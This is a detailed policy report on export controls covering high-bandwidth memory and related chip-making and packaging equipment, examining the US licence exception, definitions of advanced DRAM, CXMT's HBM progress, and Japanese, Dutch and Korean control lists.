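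The US exemption for countries with equivalent controls covers chip-making tools but not HBM. US officials described the exemption to CSIS as an incentive for South Korea. Even if South Korea added HBM to its own control list, a Korean company would still need US permission to send HBM to a Chinese buyer, and might then need Korean permission too.

### Who needs a licence and who can get one

The licence requirement covers shipments to China, Macau and other D:5 countries. An exporter also needs a licence if it knows that HBM is going to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places, even if the delivery address is elsewhere. CSIS gives the example of Huawei, which cannot legally avoid the control by having a subsidiary buy advanced HBM in Vietnam.

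| Buyer | Delivered to | Licence needed? | How officials review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company | China | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Korean company's subsidiary | China | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Chinese company's subsidiary | Vietnam | Yes, if the exporter knows | Presumption of denial |
| Vietnamese company | Vietnam | No, unless another end-use or end-user rule applies | – |

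The country-based licence requirement for AI processors covers more destinations than the one for HBM, including many in groups D:1 and D:4, where the United States has other security or proliferation concerns. BIS deliberately made the HBM requirement narrower. A company in one of those countries, such as Vietnam, may therefore be able to buy loose HBM stacks without a licence but need one for a finished AI processor.

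The presumption of approval depends on where a plant's owner is headquartered, which is an imperfect guide to who will use the memory. A Korean company's plant in China, for example, might package chips for a Chinese customer. Officials can still refuse an application or attach conditions.

The control also covers software and technology for developing or producing listed HBM. *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, by the American law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that sending them to the same destinations and companies requires a licence. "Deemed exports", in which a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national without sending it to that person's country, are exempt. Micron could therefore let a Chinese engineer in Idaho work with its HBM technology without a licence under this entry, but would need one to send that technology to a company in China.

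BIS also required exporters to list 3A090.c on the commercial invoice. This gives each later holder of the goods a record that they are controlled, which would help anyone trying to trace stacks through several companies.

### License Exception HBM as a counting system

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows exporters to ship HBM stacks without applying for a licence if they meet conditions set in advance. It requires some exporters to account for each stack they ship.

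The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or in Country Group A:5, a list of close partners that includes South Korea and Japan, and must not have an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron all qualify. The other main conditions are:

1. The stack's density must be below 3.3.
2. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the HBM directly, and no other rule may prohibit that company from receiving it.
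3. The exporter must ship the HBM directly to the site that will package it with the processor.
4. The finished chip must stay within specified limits on processing performance.

The exception does not cover sales to distributors or to intermediate recipients other than freight or customs agents hired by the packaging site. BIS wanted to know who had designed the chip and to keep the HBM from traders who might divert it. Packaging cannot take place at a facility in China that makes advanced-node chips, which include modern logic processors.

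The exception depends on the performance of the finished chip, though CSIS summarised it more loosely as barring the use of HBM for AI. A Chinese designer of network equipment might therefore qualify, and so might the designer of a chip that does some AI work but stays within the performance limits. An exporter can compare a chip's performance with a threshold more easily than it can find out what a customer's customers will do with the chip.

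The requirements after delivery depend on who owns the packaging site. If the site is headquartered in the United States, an A:5 country or an A:6 country (a second group of partners, which includes Taiwan), and has no ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, it only has to confirm in writing to the company that produced the chips that it packaged the HBM and sent it to the named designer. BIS can ask for a copy of the confirmation. The regulation does not require anyone to count the stacks that come out.

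Any other packaging site, such as one owned by a Chinese company, must return the finished chips to the exporter. The exporter can deliver them to the designer only after checking that the number of HBM units inside matches the number it sent. A Chinese designer using a Chinese packaging company might therefore have to wait while its chips went to South Korea and back.

BIS presented the exception as covering packaging sites that US or allied companies own and operate, but the regulation also allows other sites under this return-and-count procedure. This leaves some doubt about how far BIS meant to trust Chinese packaging companies.

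Suppose SK hynix sends 10,000 HBM2 stacks to a site of this kind, for chips that each need four. With no losses, 2,500 chips should come back. If 2,480 come back, they contain 9,920 stacks, a shortfall of 0.8%. If 2,470 come back, they contain 9,880 stacks, a shortfall of 1.2%.

A discrepancy of more than 1% is a "red flag", the term BIS uses for a warning sign that an exporter has to look into. In the second case SK hynix could not send the finished chips to the designer, or ship any more listed HBM to that designer or packaging site, until it had resolved the problem. If it could not do so, it would have to report to BIS within 60 days of finding the discrepancy. The report has to cover:

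- the date of shipment and the quantities sent and returned;
- the designer or consignee, and the name and address of the packaging site;
- the end use;
- what the exporter has done, or plans to do, to resolve the discrepancy.

The suspension of trade probably gives companies a stronger incentive to find the missing stacks than the report does. A designer whose chips are held in the exporter's warehouse has a good reason to help, and so does a packaging company that wants the next order.

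The method counts stacks in finished chips and makes no separate allowance for stacks that the packaging site ruins. Advanced packaging is difficult, so a new production line might lose more than 1% of its stacks for innocent reasons. The exporter could presumably resolve the red flag by examining the scrap, but the regulation does not require the site to return it. The regulation also does not specify how to count stacks. For a known design, the exporter could multiply the number of chips by the number of stacks in each and check a sample with X-rays.

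The 1% tolerance also covers more stacks as the volume of trade grows, from 100 in 10,000 to 10,000 in a million. A system designed to detect diversion would normally add up small discrepancies over time as well as check each one, but the regulation does not explicitly require a running total.

BIS expected only about ten discrepancy reports a year. It does not routinely receive a record of all the stacks that companies send and get back, though it can ask for the confirmations. US export declarations provide another partial record. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), a notice to companies that file these declarations, assigned the exception its own code, C71, so officials can pick out the shipments that use it. A stack shipped directly from a Korean factory to China would not normally appear in the declarations.

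The procedure applies only to older HBM. HBM3 and HBM3E are far above the density limit, so they need a licence or some other authorisation even if the exporter is willing to count units. The procedure could work for newer stacks, since matching units doesn't depend on their speed, but BIS has limited it to products it considers less sensitive.

### HBM already packaged with a processor

Entry 3A090.c no longer covers an HBM stack that has been packaged with a processor if the combined chip's main function is processing. The combined chip has its own classification, which may be 3A090.a or 3A090.b, the entries for AI processors, or another part of the list.

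BIS explained that it was concerned about HBM sold separately, which a Chinese company could combine with its own processor. For HBM inside a finished product, it considered the controls on that product sufficient. This also keeps a computer or consumer device from becoming a controlled item merely because it contains HBM.

The processor entries use a different measure, total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. In an example from BIS, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. That is enough for 3A090.a if the chip meets the entry's other terms. A chip with a lower score can also be covered if its score is high relative to its area.

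The exclusion needed a further qualification because every HBM stack contains some logic in its base die. An exporter might otherwise argue that any ordinary stack combined memory and logic and was therefore outside the entry. The technical note prevents this by including HBM permanently attached to a logic chip that serves as a control interface. This has become more important with HBM4, since SK hynix and Samsung now make the base die with logic processes.

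"Dominant function" is a matter of judgement, unlike the density threshold. An AI processor with six stacks beside it is clearly for processing data, and a stack with a simple base die is clearly for storing it. But memory makers are interested in putting more computing into the base die, and the entry has no numerical threshold for when such a product becomes a processor.

*AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* (Tom's Hardware) reports that smugglers have abused the co-packaging exclusion to get HBM from South Korea into China.

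### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax the HBM control as part of a trade deal. Later US rules made licenses easier to get for some finished processors, but not for separate HBM stacks.

In January 2026, BIS introduced case-by-case review for AI processors going to China if their total processing performance is below 21,000 and their total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. At 1,200 GB/s per stack, a processor could have five HBM3E stacks and stay under the bandwidth limit, but not six. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting a licence for HBM3E inside an American processor than for the same stacks on their own. This fits the HBM entry's original aim of slowing China's production of its own AI chips, but it makes the entry a poor guide to how much advanced memory reaches China.

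BIS used total bandwidth for finished processors and bandwidth density for separate stacks. The difference makes sense because a buyer of separate stacks can make up for a low limit on each stack's total bandwidth by adding more stacks to a chip, whereas the number in a finished processor is fixed.

The November 2026 rule on data centres also left out separate HBM stacks. Its new end-use control covers AI processors but excludes 3A090.c, the entry for HBM. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions. BIS put this requirement in a paragraph of the regulations from which it had excluded HBM in December 2024, so it probably does not apply to stacks shipped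 on their own.

The same rule does affect HBM once it is part of a chip. Since January 2025, chip manufacturers and packaging companies have had to presume that certain advanced logic chips belong in 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise. The November rule left fewer ways to overcome that presumption when BIS has not approved or authorised the chip's designer, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. A packaging company that joins HBM to such a designer's processor will therefore find it harder to export the finished product as an unlisted chip.

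The exception for older HBM has not changed since the December 2024 rule. BIS's current text cites only that rule as its source and still has the 3.3 ceiling and the 1% tolerance.

In December 2024 BIS temporarily added HBM to a general licence that lets companies use suppliers in China for some work without applying for individual licences. If the HBM goes into a product that is not a listed AI chip or computer, the finished product can be used anywhere, subject to any other controls on it. BIS included this because some HBM goes into consumer electronics. The rule set the HBM part of the licence to expire on 31 December 2026, to give companies time to adjust.

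## US controls on DRAM makers in China

Chinese companies that cannot import HBM can try to make their own, which the United States has also tried to limit. Many of the limits depend on whether a plant makes "advanced" DRAM, a term that BIS has defined in three ways since October 2022. Suppliers need a US licence to send such a plant many goods that they can sell to other Chinese chipmakers without one.

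### Why limits on DRAM also limit HBM

HBM is made by stacking DRAM dies, so a company needs suitable dies to make it. DRAM makers name their recent process generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1α, 1β and 1γ, and each fits more memory into the same area than the last. In late 2025 Zakaria put CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, at 1z and the three leading companies at 1γ. He judged 1z good enough for HBM up to HBM3.

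Lithography is the main obstacle after that. Micron reached 1β with deep ultraviolet machines by patterning the same layer several times, and used extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for just one layer at 1γ. Zakaria thinks CXMT could follow Micron to 1β but would probably stall at 1γ, because export controls keep EUV machines out of China. Stalling there would make it difficult to produce HBM4E, the generation after HBM4. He sees etching and deposition as smaller obstacles for CXMT, because Chinese toolmakers already have products for both.

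CXMT needs a base die as well as good DRAM dies to make HBM. The best base dies for HBM4 are made on logic processes that Chinese foundries struggle to run at a good yield. Using a DRAM process instead would reduce the stack's bandwidth by an estimated 10%.

### How BIS defines advanced DRAM

The October 2022 test was a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the distance from one line in a repeating pattern to the next. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave two reasons for dropping the test: manufacturers could use more compact cells or stacking to fit much more memory into the same area without reducing the half-pitch, and the test did not capture HBM.

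| Test | October 2022 | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch | 18 nm or less | – | – |
| Area of one memory cell | – | Below 0.0019 µm² | Below 0.0026 µm² |
| Memory density | – | Above 0.288 Gb/mm² | Above 0.20 Gb/mm² |
| TSVs per die | – | – | More than 3,000 |

Since December 2024 a chip has had to meet only one of the tests in force to count as advanced.

BIS took the December figures from the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast of chip technology. A standard DRAM cell covers the area of six squares whose sides equal the half-pitch, so the roadmap's cell area for 18-nanometre DRAM is 6 × 0.018², or 0.00194 square micrometres. BIS set the area limit slightly lower, at 0.0019, and required a density above the roadmap's 0.288. A chip with exactly the roadmap's 18-nanometre dimensions would therefore have met the 2022 test but narrowly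 failed both of the new ones.

The larger problem was that the roadmap's figures came from a theoretical model and did not fully cover the 18-nanometre DRAM that factories made, as BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's journal of new rules. The January limit of 0.0026 square micrometres would correspond to a half-pitch of about 21 nanometres under the six-square formula.

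BIS called the January change a technical correction, which fits its intention to keep the reach of the 2022 test. But the change had a practical effect. By BIS's account, it brought in DRAM plants that the December definition had left out for the six weeks between the two rules.

The density test can cover HBM made from old dies because BIS divides the capacity of the whole stack by its footprint. The early HBM2 stack described above held 4 gigabytes, or 32 gigabits, on about 92 square millimetres. That is 0.35 gigabits per square millimetre, which exceeds both the December and January limits.

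The December rule contained a mistake here too. The limit was in gigabits, but the note on the calculation used gigabytes, which are eight times larger. Anyone who followed the note would have got 0.04 for the same HBM2 stack and concluded that it was well below the limit. BIS corrected the note in January.

### Why the definition counts through-silicon vias

In the January rule, BIS explains only that it added the TSV count to make sure the definition covered all the DRAM it was meant to. Without the count, the definition would probably have missed a plant that makes dies for HBM and leaves the stacking to someone else. Each die has only a fraction of the finished stack's density, and a die made on an older process may have cells too large to meet the area test. But the die already has its TSVs, because HBM makers usually form them on the DRAM wafer before thinning and cutting it.

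The definition otherwise describes front-end work, but it includes a packaging feature, the number of through-silicon vias (TSVs) in a die, because a high count is good evidence that the die is intended for stacking, whatever its process generation. An ordinary DRAM die connects to its package at the surface and does not need thousands of vias. An HBM3 die needs them because the stack has 1,024 data lines, plus connections for power and control.

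The via count also makes up for a weakness in the control on TSV etchers. CXMT may not need an imported etcher, because the Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura sell their own. If CXMT uses a Chinese etcher to make dies with more than 3,000 vias, the plant still counts as an advanced DRAM plant, and its American suppliers still need licences for other goods.

A company could try to avoid this by having a separate packaging firm add the vias to plain DRAM wafers. BIS exempts packaging steps that do not change a chip's technology level, but adding vias would turn an ordinary die into an advanced one under the definition, so the exemption probably would not apply.

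The threshold may be rather close to what CXMT makes. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), a short Hungarian news item, reports that CXMT's new HBM has 3,000 TSVs per layer. No better source confirms this figure, which may be rounded. If it is exact, the die would fall just outside a test that requires *more than* 3,000, and BIS would have to rely on cell area or density.

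Outsiders also cannot easily check the via count. A supplier would have to get it from the manufacturer or examine a die. If the production line has not started, the supplier would have to rely on the buyer's plans.

### What CXMT can still buy

BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List in December 2024 but did not include CXMT. CXMT was still not on the list when AI Frontiers reviewed the controls in February 2026.

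CXMT is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which limits the Pentagon's own dealings with a company but does not stop a toolmaker from selling to it. The Pentagon first listed CXMT in January 2025. In February 2026 it issued a new version without CXMT and YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, then withdrew that version. DIGITIMES's *YMTC, CXMT relisting shows US-China tech controls are moving beyond chips* (2026) reported in June that both companies had returned to the list.

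CXMT's access to equipment depends largely on what each plant makes. Tools in 3B001, such as TSV etchers, need a licence for any plant in China. At a plant that makes advanced DRAM, end-use controls extend the requirement to items from the United States that are unlisted or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, and also restrict how Americans can support production. A plant that makes only older DRAM can buy bonders and grinders without a licence. CXMT's 1z lines are almost certainly in the advanced category, because 1z is two generations after 1x, which is roughly the 18-nanometre generation BIS was targeting.

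In its January 2025 rule, BIS narrowed the difference between listed and unlisted companies by extending the foreign direct product rule for "Footnote 5" buyers to any plant in China that makes advanced logic or DRAM. The extended rule covers many foreign-made tools, including some in the AT-only entries, but it applies only if the exporter knows or has reason to know what the plant makes. Toolmakers from exempt countries such as Japan and the Netherlands still avoid most of these requirements.

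AI Frontiers names Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and ASML of the Netherlands as sources of CXMT's equipment. Some of the equipment predates the current rules.

### Should BIS list CXMT?

AI Frontiers argues that BIS should put CXMT on the Entity List because the company leads China's efforts to make HBM. A listing would apply to all its plants, so suppliers would no longer have to work out which ones make advanced DRAM. CXMT would also find it harder to order a tool for an older plant and use it in a newer one.

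Some supporters also point to CXMT's conduct. SemiAnalysis wrote after IEDM, an annual conference on chip technology, that CXMT had "openly flaunted their violation of multiple export controls". But the rules restrict what suppliers can provide, so a Chinese company's presentation of an advanced chip does not by itself show that the company or any particular supplier broke them.

The main argument against adding CXMT to the Entity List is that it might not work without Japan's cooperation. Tokyo Electron gets 45% of its revenue from China, and AI Frontiers attributes CXMT's absence from the list to Japanese lobbying on Tokyo Electron's behalf. Japan's government has less legal power than BIS to impose restrictions on particular foreign companies. If Washington listed CXMT and kept Japan's exemption, some orders could move from Applied Materials and Lam to Tokyo Electron. AI Frontiers recommends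 that the United States press Japan to change its law and, as a last resort, withdraw Japan's exemption.

Listing CXMT would also hurt trade talks and buyers of ordinary memory. News outlets reported in May 2025 that BIS was considering a listing, but according to AI Frontiers, it probably shelved the idea for diplomatic reasons. By one estimate, DRAM prices rose 50% in the last quarter of 2025. CXMT is the world's fourth-largest producer, so cutting off its equipment supply could prolong the shortage. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, also names CXMT.

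Listing CXMT would probably have made more difference in 2022 than it would now, since the end-use controls already cover its advanced plants. Listing it now would give exporters more certainty and extend the controls to its older plants.

### Samsung and SK hynix plants in China

The definition of an advanced chip also covers some logic chips and NAND, the flash memory in storage drives. It applies to foreign-owned plants as well. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an. SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, where it agreed to buy Intel's factory for $9 billion in 2020. Without an exemption, both companies would have needed licences to keep supplying these plants with American tools.

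At first, BIS let SK hynix bring in American chipmaking equipment, in effect indefinitely, by expanding its status as a "validated end user" in 2023 (Nam 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*). BIS approves validated end users in advance, so suppliers can send specified goods to their named sites without applying for a license each time.

The Commerce Department announced in August 2025 that it would end these authorisations for foreign chipmakers, calling them a "Biden-era loophole". They lapsed at the end of the year. The annual licences that replaced them limit the quantities of equipment and technology that suppliers can send. The licences allow the companies to keep their plants running but not to expand capacity or upgrade the technology. SK hynix received approval for 2026 and was still negotiating for 2027 in early November.

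Reuters reported on 4 November 2026, citing people familiar with the talks, that US officials were holding up licences to equip SK hynix's second plant in Dalian (carried by AsiaOne as *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions*, 2026). The dispute is over what counts as expansion. SK hynix argues that it would only be installing tools in an existing, empty cleanroom. Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler repeated in late October that the United States did not want more American tools going to China to expand or upgrade capacity, although his department had not formally refused the licences.

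SK Hynix can offer investment in the United States in return. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans two NAND plants in New York costing about $45 billion and says it needs revenue from Dalian to help pay for them. SK Hynix executives had met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August.

The ban may not stop all upgrades. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reported in August that both companies were spending more on equipment for their Chinese NAND plants through 2027 and upgrading existing lines. The companies may be using tools that need no US licence, or officials may treat some improvements as maintenance.

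The annual licences make equipment easier to track than the old status did, because each year the company has to tell BIS what its plants need, and BIS sets a quantity. The old status was open-ended and required no yearly forecast.

### Chinese HBM in late 2026

CXMT has started making HBM3E, but with a low yield and in small quantities. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* was the first report of this. Reuters added figures on 28 October 2026, from two people familiar with the matter. According to Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, they told Reuters that:

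- 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with around 70% at SK hynix;
- CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese designers of AI chips;
- it expected to begin limited production within two months;
- in tests, the product performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E.

None of this comes from CXMT, which rarely comments publicly on its technology. The yield figures in later articles come from the Reuters report.

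Some details changed as the story spread. HardverFokusz.hu cites Reuters as saying that *mass* production would start at the end of 2026, but Reuters' source spoke of limited production. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says mass production could come in 2027. Risk production is an early run before the manufacturer has finished proving the process.

The test results fit Zakaria's view that CXMT's 1z dies were good enough for HBM3 but not much more. They also show why a generation name is a poor measure of capability, because CXMT can call a stack HBM3E without matching Korean HBM3E.

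At these yields, CXMT has to start roughly 2.3 to 3.5 times as much production as SK hynix for each usable unit. HardverFokusz.hu also gives yields of 30% for the front end and 70% for the back end. Its wording is confused, but the two multiply to 21%, which is consistent with the Reuters range. If the split is right, CXMT loses far more at the DRAM stage than in stacking, and controls on front-end tools are hurting it more than controls on bonders would. Zakaria had expected the stacking method to cause much of the problem, and cited experts who doubted that CXMT's HBM3 yield would pass 40% before the second half of 2026.

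Estimates of volume are much less reliable. In February AI Frontiers guessed that Chinese companies could make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, mostly HBM3, enough for about 600,000 AI chips. It assumed that each chip would use eight stacks and that 70% of the finished AI chips would work. The 600,000 figure is correct only if "dies" means complete stacks, since 7 million ÷ 8 × 0.7 is about 610,000. If it means single dies in eight-layer stacks, the result is about 77,000 chips.

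Even the lower figure may have been optimistic. In *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, Downing (2026) wrote on 25 November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume.

Huawei announced plans for its own HBM in September 2025, and according to Downing, it was shipping some by November 2026 without naming the manufacturer. AI Frontiers thought that CXMT might make the memory, or that Huawei might make it with partners.

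## Japanese, Dutch and Korean lists and their reach into packaging

CXMT buys equipment from Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASML of the Netherlands as well as from American companies, so Japanese and Dutch law also affect what it can buy. Since May 2025 Japan has required a licence for the same two kinds of TSV etcher that the United States controls. Japan has not added bonders, grinders or dicing machines to its list since 2023, and the Dutch government has announced no controls on them. South Korea's position matters because Korean companies make most HBM and many of the thermocompression bonders that stack it.

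### How Japan licenses chip-making tools

Japan controls exports under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which requires exporters of listed items to get permission from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). A cabinet order sets out broad categories, such as equipment for making semiconductors, and a ministerial ordinance gives the technical specifications. METI can therefore add a new kind of chip-making tool by amending the ordinance alone, as it did in 2023.

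Japan's controls require a licence to export a listed tool to any destination. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, an introduction to English translations of the 2023 documents, makes this point and notes that much of the press speculated that China was the target.

The destination still affects how hard a licence is to get. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes a simpler application process for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. According to *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), these are the Wassenaar Arrangement members other than Japan and Russia, plus Taiwan and Singapore, and exporters can use bulk licences for them. Exports to China need individual licences, which METI refuses if it is concerned about military diversion. Hamamoto, whose company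 sells export compliance software, says advanced equipment for China faces "a high bar".

METI's published explanations of the additions do not set a presumption of denial for China. Japanese exporters have to apply or ask METI to find out how officials will approach an application, which American exporters can read in the U.S. regulations.

### The 23 tools of July 2023

METI proposed adding 23 kinds of chip-making equipment to Japan's export control list on 31 March 2023. *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary by the Japanese export control organisation CISTEC, reports the minister's explanation that advanced chips could threaten international peace if used in military equipment, and that the new controls would supplement the Wassenaar list. The minister also said that METI had considered other countries' latest controls on these tools.

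The additions took effect on 23 July 2023. METI's overview, *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023), divides them by production step: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for annealing and inspection.

Many of the Japanese items closely match those that BIS added to the US list three months later. For example, both lists cover machines that etch silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon. They also have the same gap in packaging equipment. METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令* (2023) adds no machine for bonding, grinding or dicing, and its only electroplating item is for cobalt, not the copper used in TSVs.

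One of the 2023 entries may nevertheless have covered some TSV etchers. It applies to machines for vertical dry etching that have all of these features:

- a pulsed radio-frequency power source;
- a gas valve that switches in less than 300 milliseconds;
- an electrostatic chuck, which holds the wafer in place by electric charge, with at least 20 separate temperature zones.

The entry sets no limit on hole width or material. The Bosch process for through-silicon vias (TSVs) alternates between gases, so a fast valve is useful in an etcher that makes them. Whether a particular model also had the other two features would depend on its design. METI widened this entry in May 2025 to include valves that switch in less than 500 milliseconds and chucks with ten or more zones.

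### Japan's packaging entries of May 2025

METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024) describes its first major revision of the 23 entries, which changed seven of them from September 2024, partly to keep competition fair between toolmakers in different countries. The revision also added scanning electron microscopes for imaging chips, which BIS listed the same month, but it did not deal with packaging.

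Japan added packaging items to its export control list on 28 May 2025. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025) lists three that correspond to the US additions of December 2024: etchers that make through-silicon vias (TSVs), etchers that reveal TSVs after grinding, and software for designing multi-chip packages.

Japan's thresholds for etchers that make TSVs are the same as the American ones. Its entry for reveal etchers lists the same four features as the US entry, and its software entry sets the same requirements.

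METI also specifies how to calculate the variation in the depth of the holes, which has to be 2% or less:

variation = (greatest depth − smallest depth) ÷ (greatest depth + smallest depth)

Suppose the holes on a wafer are between 49 and 51 micrometres deep. The formula gives 2 ÷ 100, or 2%, so the machine meets this condition. An engineer who divided the same difference by the average depth would get 4% and wrongly conclude that the machine was outside the entry. A treaty that used the 2% threshold would therefore need to include the formula.

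Japan's list has no equivalent of the milder US tier for tools that makers of older chips also use. Japan's May 2025 additions include plasma doping machines and tools for finding wafer defects and measuring layer alignment. BIS put its new entries for these types of tool in 3B993 and 3B994, where the licence requirement depends largely on the buyer. Japan requires a licence for every buyer and destination, although METI may approve many applications.

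US exporters had to comply with controls on TSV etchers by 31 December 2024, but Japan's new entries took effect almost five months later, on 28 May 2025. The United States had already exempted shipments from Japan, so in the meantime a Japanese company could probably ship a TSV etcher to China without a licence from either country, unless the machine met the 2023 entry for dry etchers or a rule about the buyer or use applied.

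| In force | Main changes to Japan's list | Packaging items added |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2023 | 23 kinds of chip-making equipment | None |
| 8 September 2024 | Electron microscopes, quantum computers; new thresholds for seven earlier entries | None |
| 28 May 2025 | AI processors; more etching, deposition, annealing and inspection tools | TSV etchers, reveal etchers, package design software |
| 14 February 2026 | Equipment containing programmable chips; simpler test for AI processors | None |

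The February 2026 changes appear in METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025). The new entry for programmable chips covers "equipment", but METI excludes equipment in which the chips are fixed to perform a particular function. The entry therefore probably doesn't cover most bonders with such chips in their control electronics.

Hamamoto found no later change to the semiconductor entries in force as of 6 November 2026. METI had opened another set of amendments for public comment in October, but these were still a proposal.

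Goods outside the list can still need a licence under Japan's catch-all control, which METI's *外国為替令等（補完的輸出規制等）の改正の概要について* (2025) revised from October 2025.

### Japanese tools and HBM outside the new entries

Disco, a Tokyo company, makes grinders that thin wafers, as well as saws and lasers that cut them into dies. None of the additions from 2023 to 2026 covers these machines or the thermocompression bonders made by Japanese companies such as Shinkawa, Toray Engineering and Shibaura Mechatronics.

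Tokyo Electron's etchers need a licence if they meet one of the entries on METI's list, and many of its deposition machines could fall under the 2023 additions. The company also sells machines that bond whole wafers together or separate thinned wafers from their carriers, but METI has added no entry for either.

Lithography for packaging falls outside the list for a different reason: the tools print features that are too large. CISTEC's *リソグラフィ装置* (2026) reproduces the older entry for wafer scanners and steppers. For light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more, the test is:

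0.35 × wavelength in nanometres ÷ numerical aperture ≤ 45

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light a lens can gather. Canon sells packaging steppers that use light with a wavelength of 365 nanometres. To meet the test at that wavelength, a lens would need a numerical aperture of at least 2.84, but a lens working in air cannot exceed 1. The 2023 entry for deep ultraviolet scanners replaces 0.35 with 0.25, which lowers the required aperture to about 2.03, still well above that limit. No tool using this light can therefore meet either entry, even if it is useful for making interposers.

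METI has also not added HBM to its control list. The entry for AI processors it added in May 2025 covered chips that had a total processing performance of at least 6,000 and exchanged at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting links to volatile memory such as HBM. In February 2026 METI dropped the data transfer condition. An ordinary HBM stack falls outside both versions because it does not do the necessary processing. METI's examples include memory with a built-in processor, so a future stack that did enough computing could be covered.

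### The Netherlands

Dutch exporters follow the European Union's common list of dual-use goods. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation also lets a member state require licences for unlisted goods on grounds of public security. The Dutch government used this power for a regulation on advanced chip-making equipment that took effect on 1 September 2023. It requires a licence for exports to any country outside the EU, and officials decide applications case by case.

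The 2023 Dutch regulation covered ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet immersion scanners, some deposition and epitaxy machines, and protective covers for EUV masks. In September 2024 the government added two older immersion scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML had already needed US licences to send these to some Chinese plants, so one effect was to return those licensing decisions to the Dutch government. In April 2025 the government added certain measuring and inspection equipment.

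As the government described them, none of these measures dealt with packaging. They therefore leave out the main products of Besi, a Dutch company that makes hybrid bonders, thermocompression bonders and other die-attach machines. A Besi hybrid bonder aligns surfaces far more precisely than most packaging tools need to, but the Dutch lithography controls do not apply to it because it does not print a pattern.

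ASML entered the packaging market in 2025 with the XT:260, a scanner with a resolution of about 400 nanometres that uses the same 365-nanometre light as Canon's packaging steppers. The Dutch entries for deep ultraviolet scanners cover resolutions of 45 nanometres or finer, so the XT:260 is far outside them. ASML may therefore need a Dutch licence for a scanner used to make the dies in an HBM stack, but not for one that prints the wiring of the interposer beneath it.

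It is less clear whether the Netherlands controls TSV etchers. The EU added some etching equipment to its common list in November 2025, and an entry on that list would apply to Dutch exporters automatically. The answer has little effect on Dutch trade, because none of the three largest Dutch toolmakers (ASML, ASM International and Besi) specialises in etching. It matters more for a treaty, because the drafters would need to know whether the EU and US definitions cover the same machines.

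### South Korea

South Korea's trade ministry designates "strategic items" under the Foreign Trade Act. The dual-use part of its list largely follows international agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. Exporters need a licence for strategic items, and the procedure is simpler for exports to a group of trusted countries, which does not include China. Unlisted goods can require a separate catch-all licence.

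The Wassenaar list has no entry for HBM stacks, thermocompression bonders or wafer grinders, so South Korea would have to add them to its own control list to require a licence for them because of what they are. It is unclear whether it has done so since 2024. South Korea was not on the US list of exempt countries in December 2024, which suggests that it had not yet matched the US equipment controls.

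South Korea's Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology is separate from its export controls on goods, though the two are easy to confuse. The act protects "national core technologies", whose loss could harm the country's security or economy. A company that developed such a technology with public research funds needs the government's approval to transfer it abroad. In other cases, the company must notify the government, which can prohibit the transfer.

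The protected technologies include methods of designing, making, stacking and assembling advanced DRAM, so SK hynix could not freely send a Chinese company its instructions for stacking HBM. But a finished stack is a product, and selling one does not normally transfer the method of making it. Similarly, a Korean toolmaker might need approval to sell the design of a thermocompression bonder, if the government classed that design as a core technology, but not to sell the machine itself.

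This law is therefore a poor substitute for an HBM entry on the strategic-items list. It could slow the spread of Korean know-how, but it would not produce a record of how many stacks or bonders left the country.

### US rules on foreign-made tools

In December 2024 the United States extended its export controls to many foreign-made tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign equipment that was made with American technology or contained chips that depended on it. BIS introduced one foreign direct product rule based on the tool and its destination, and another based on the buyer.

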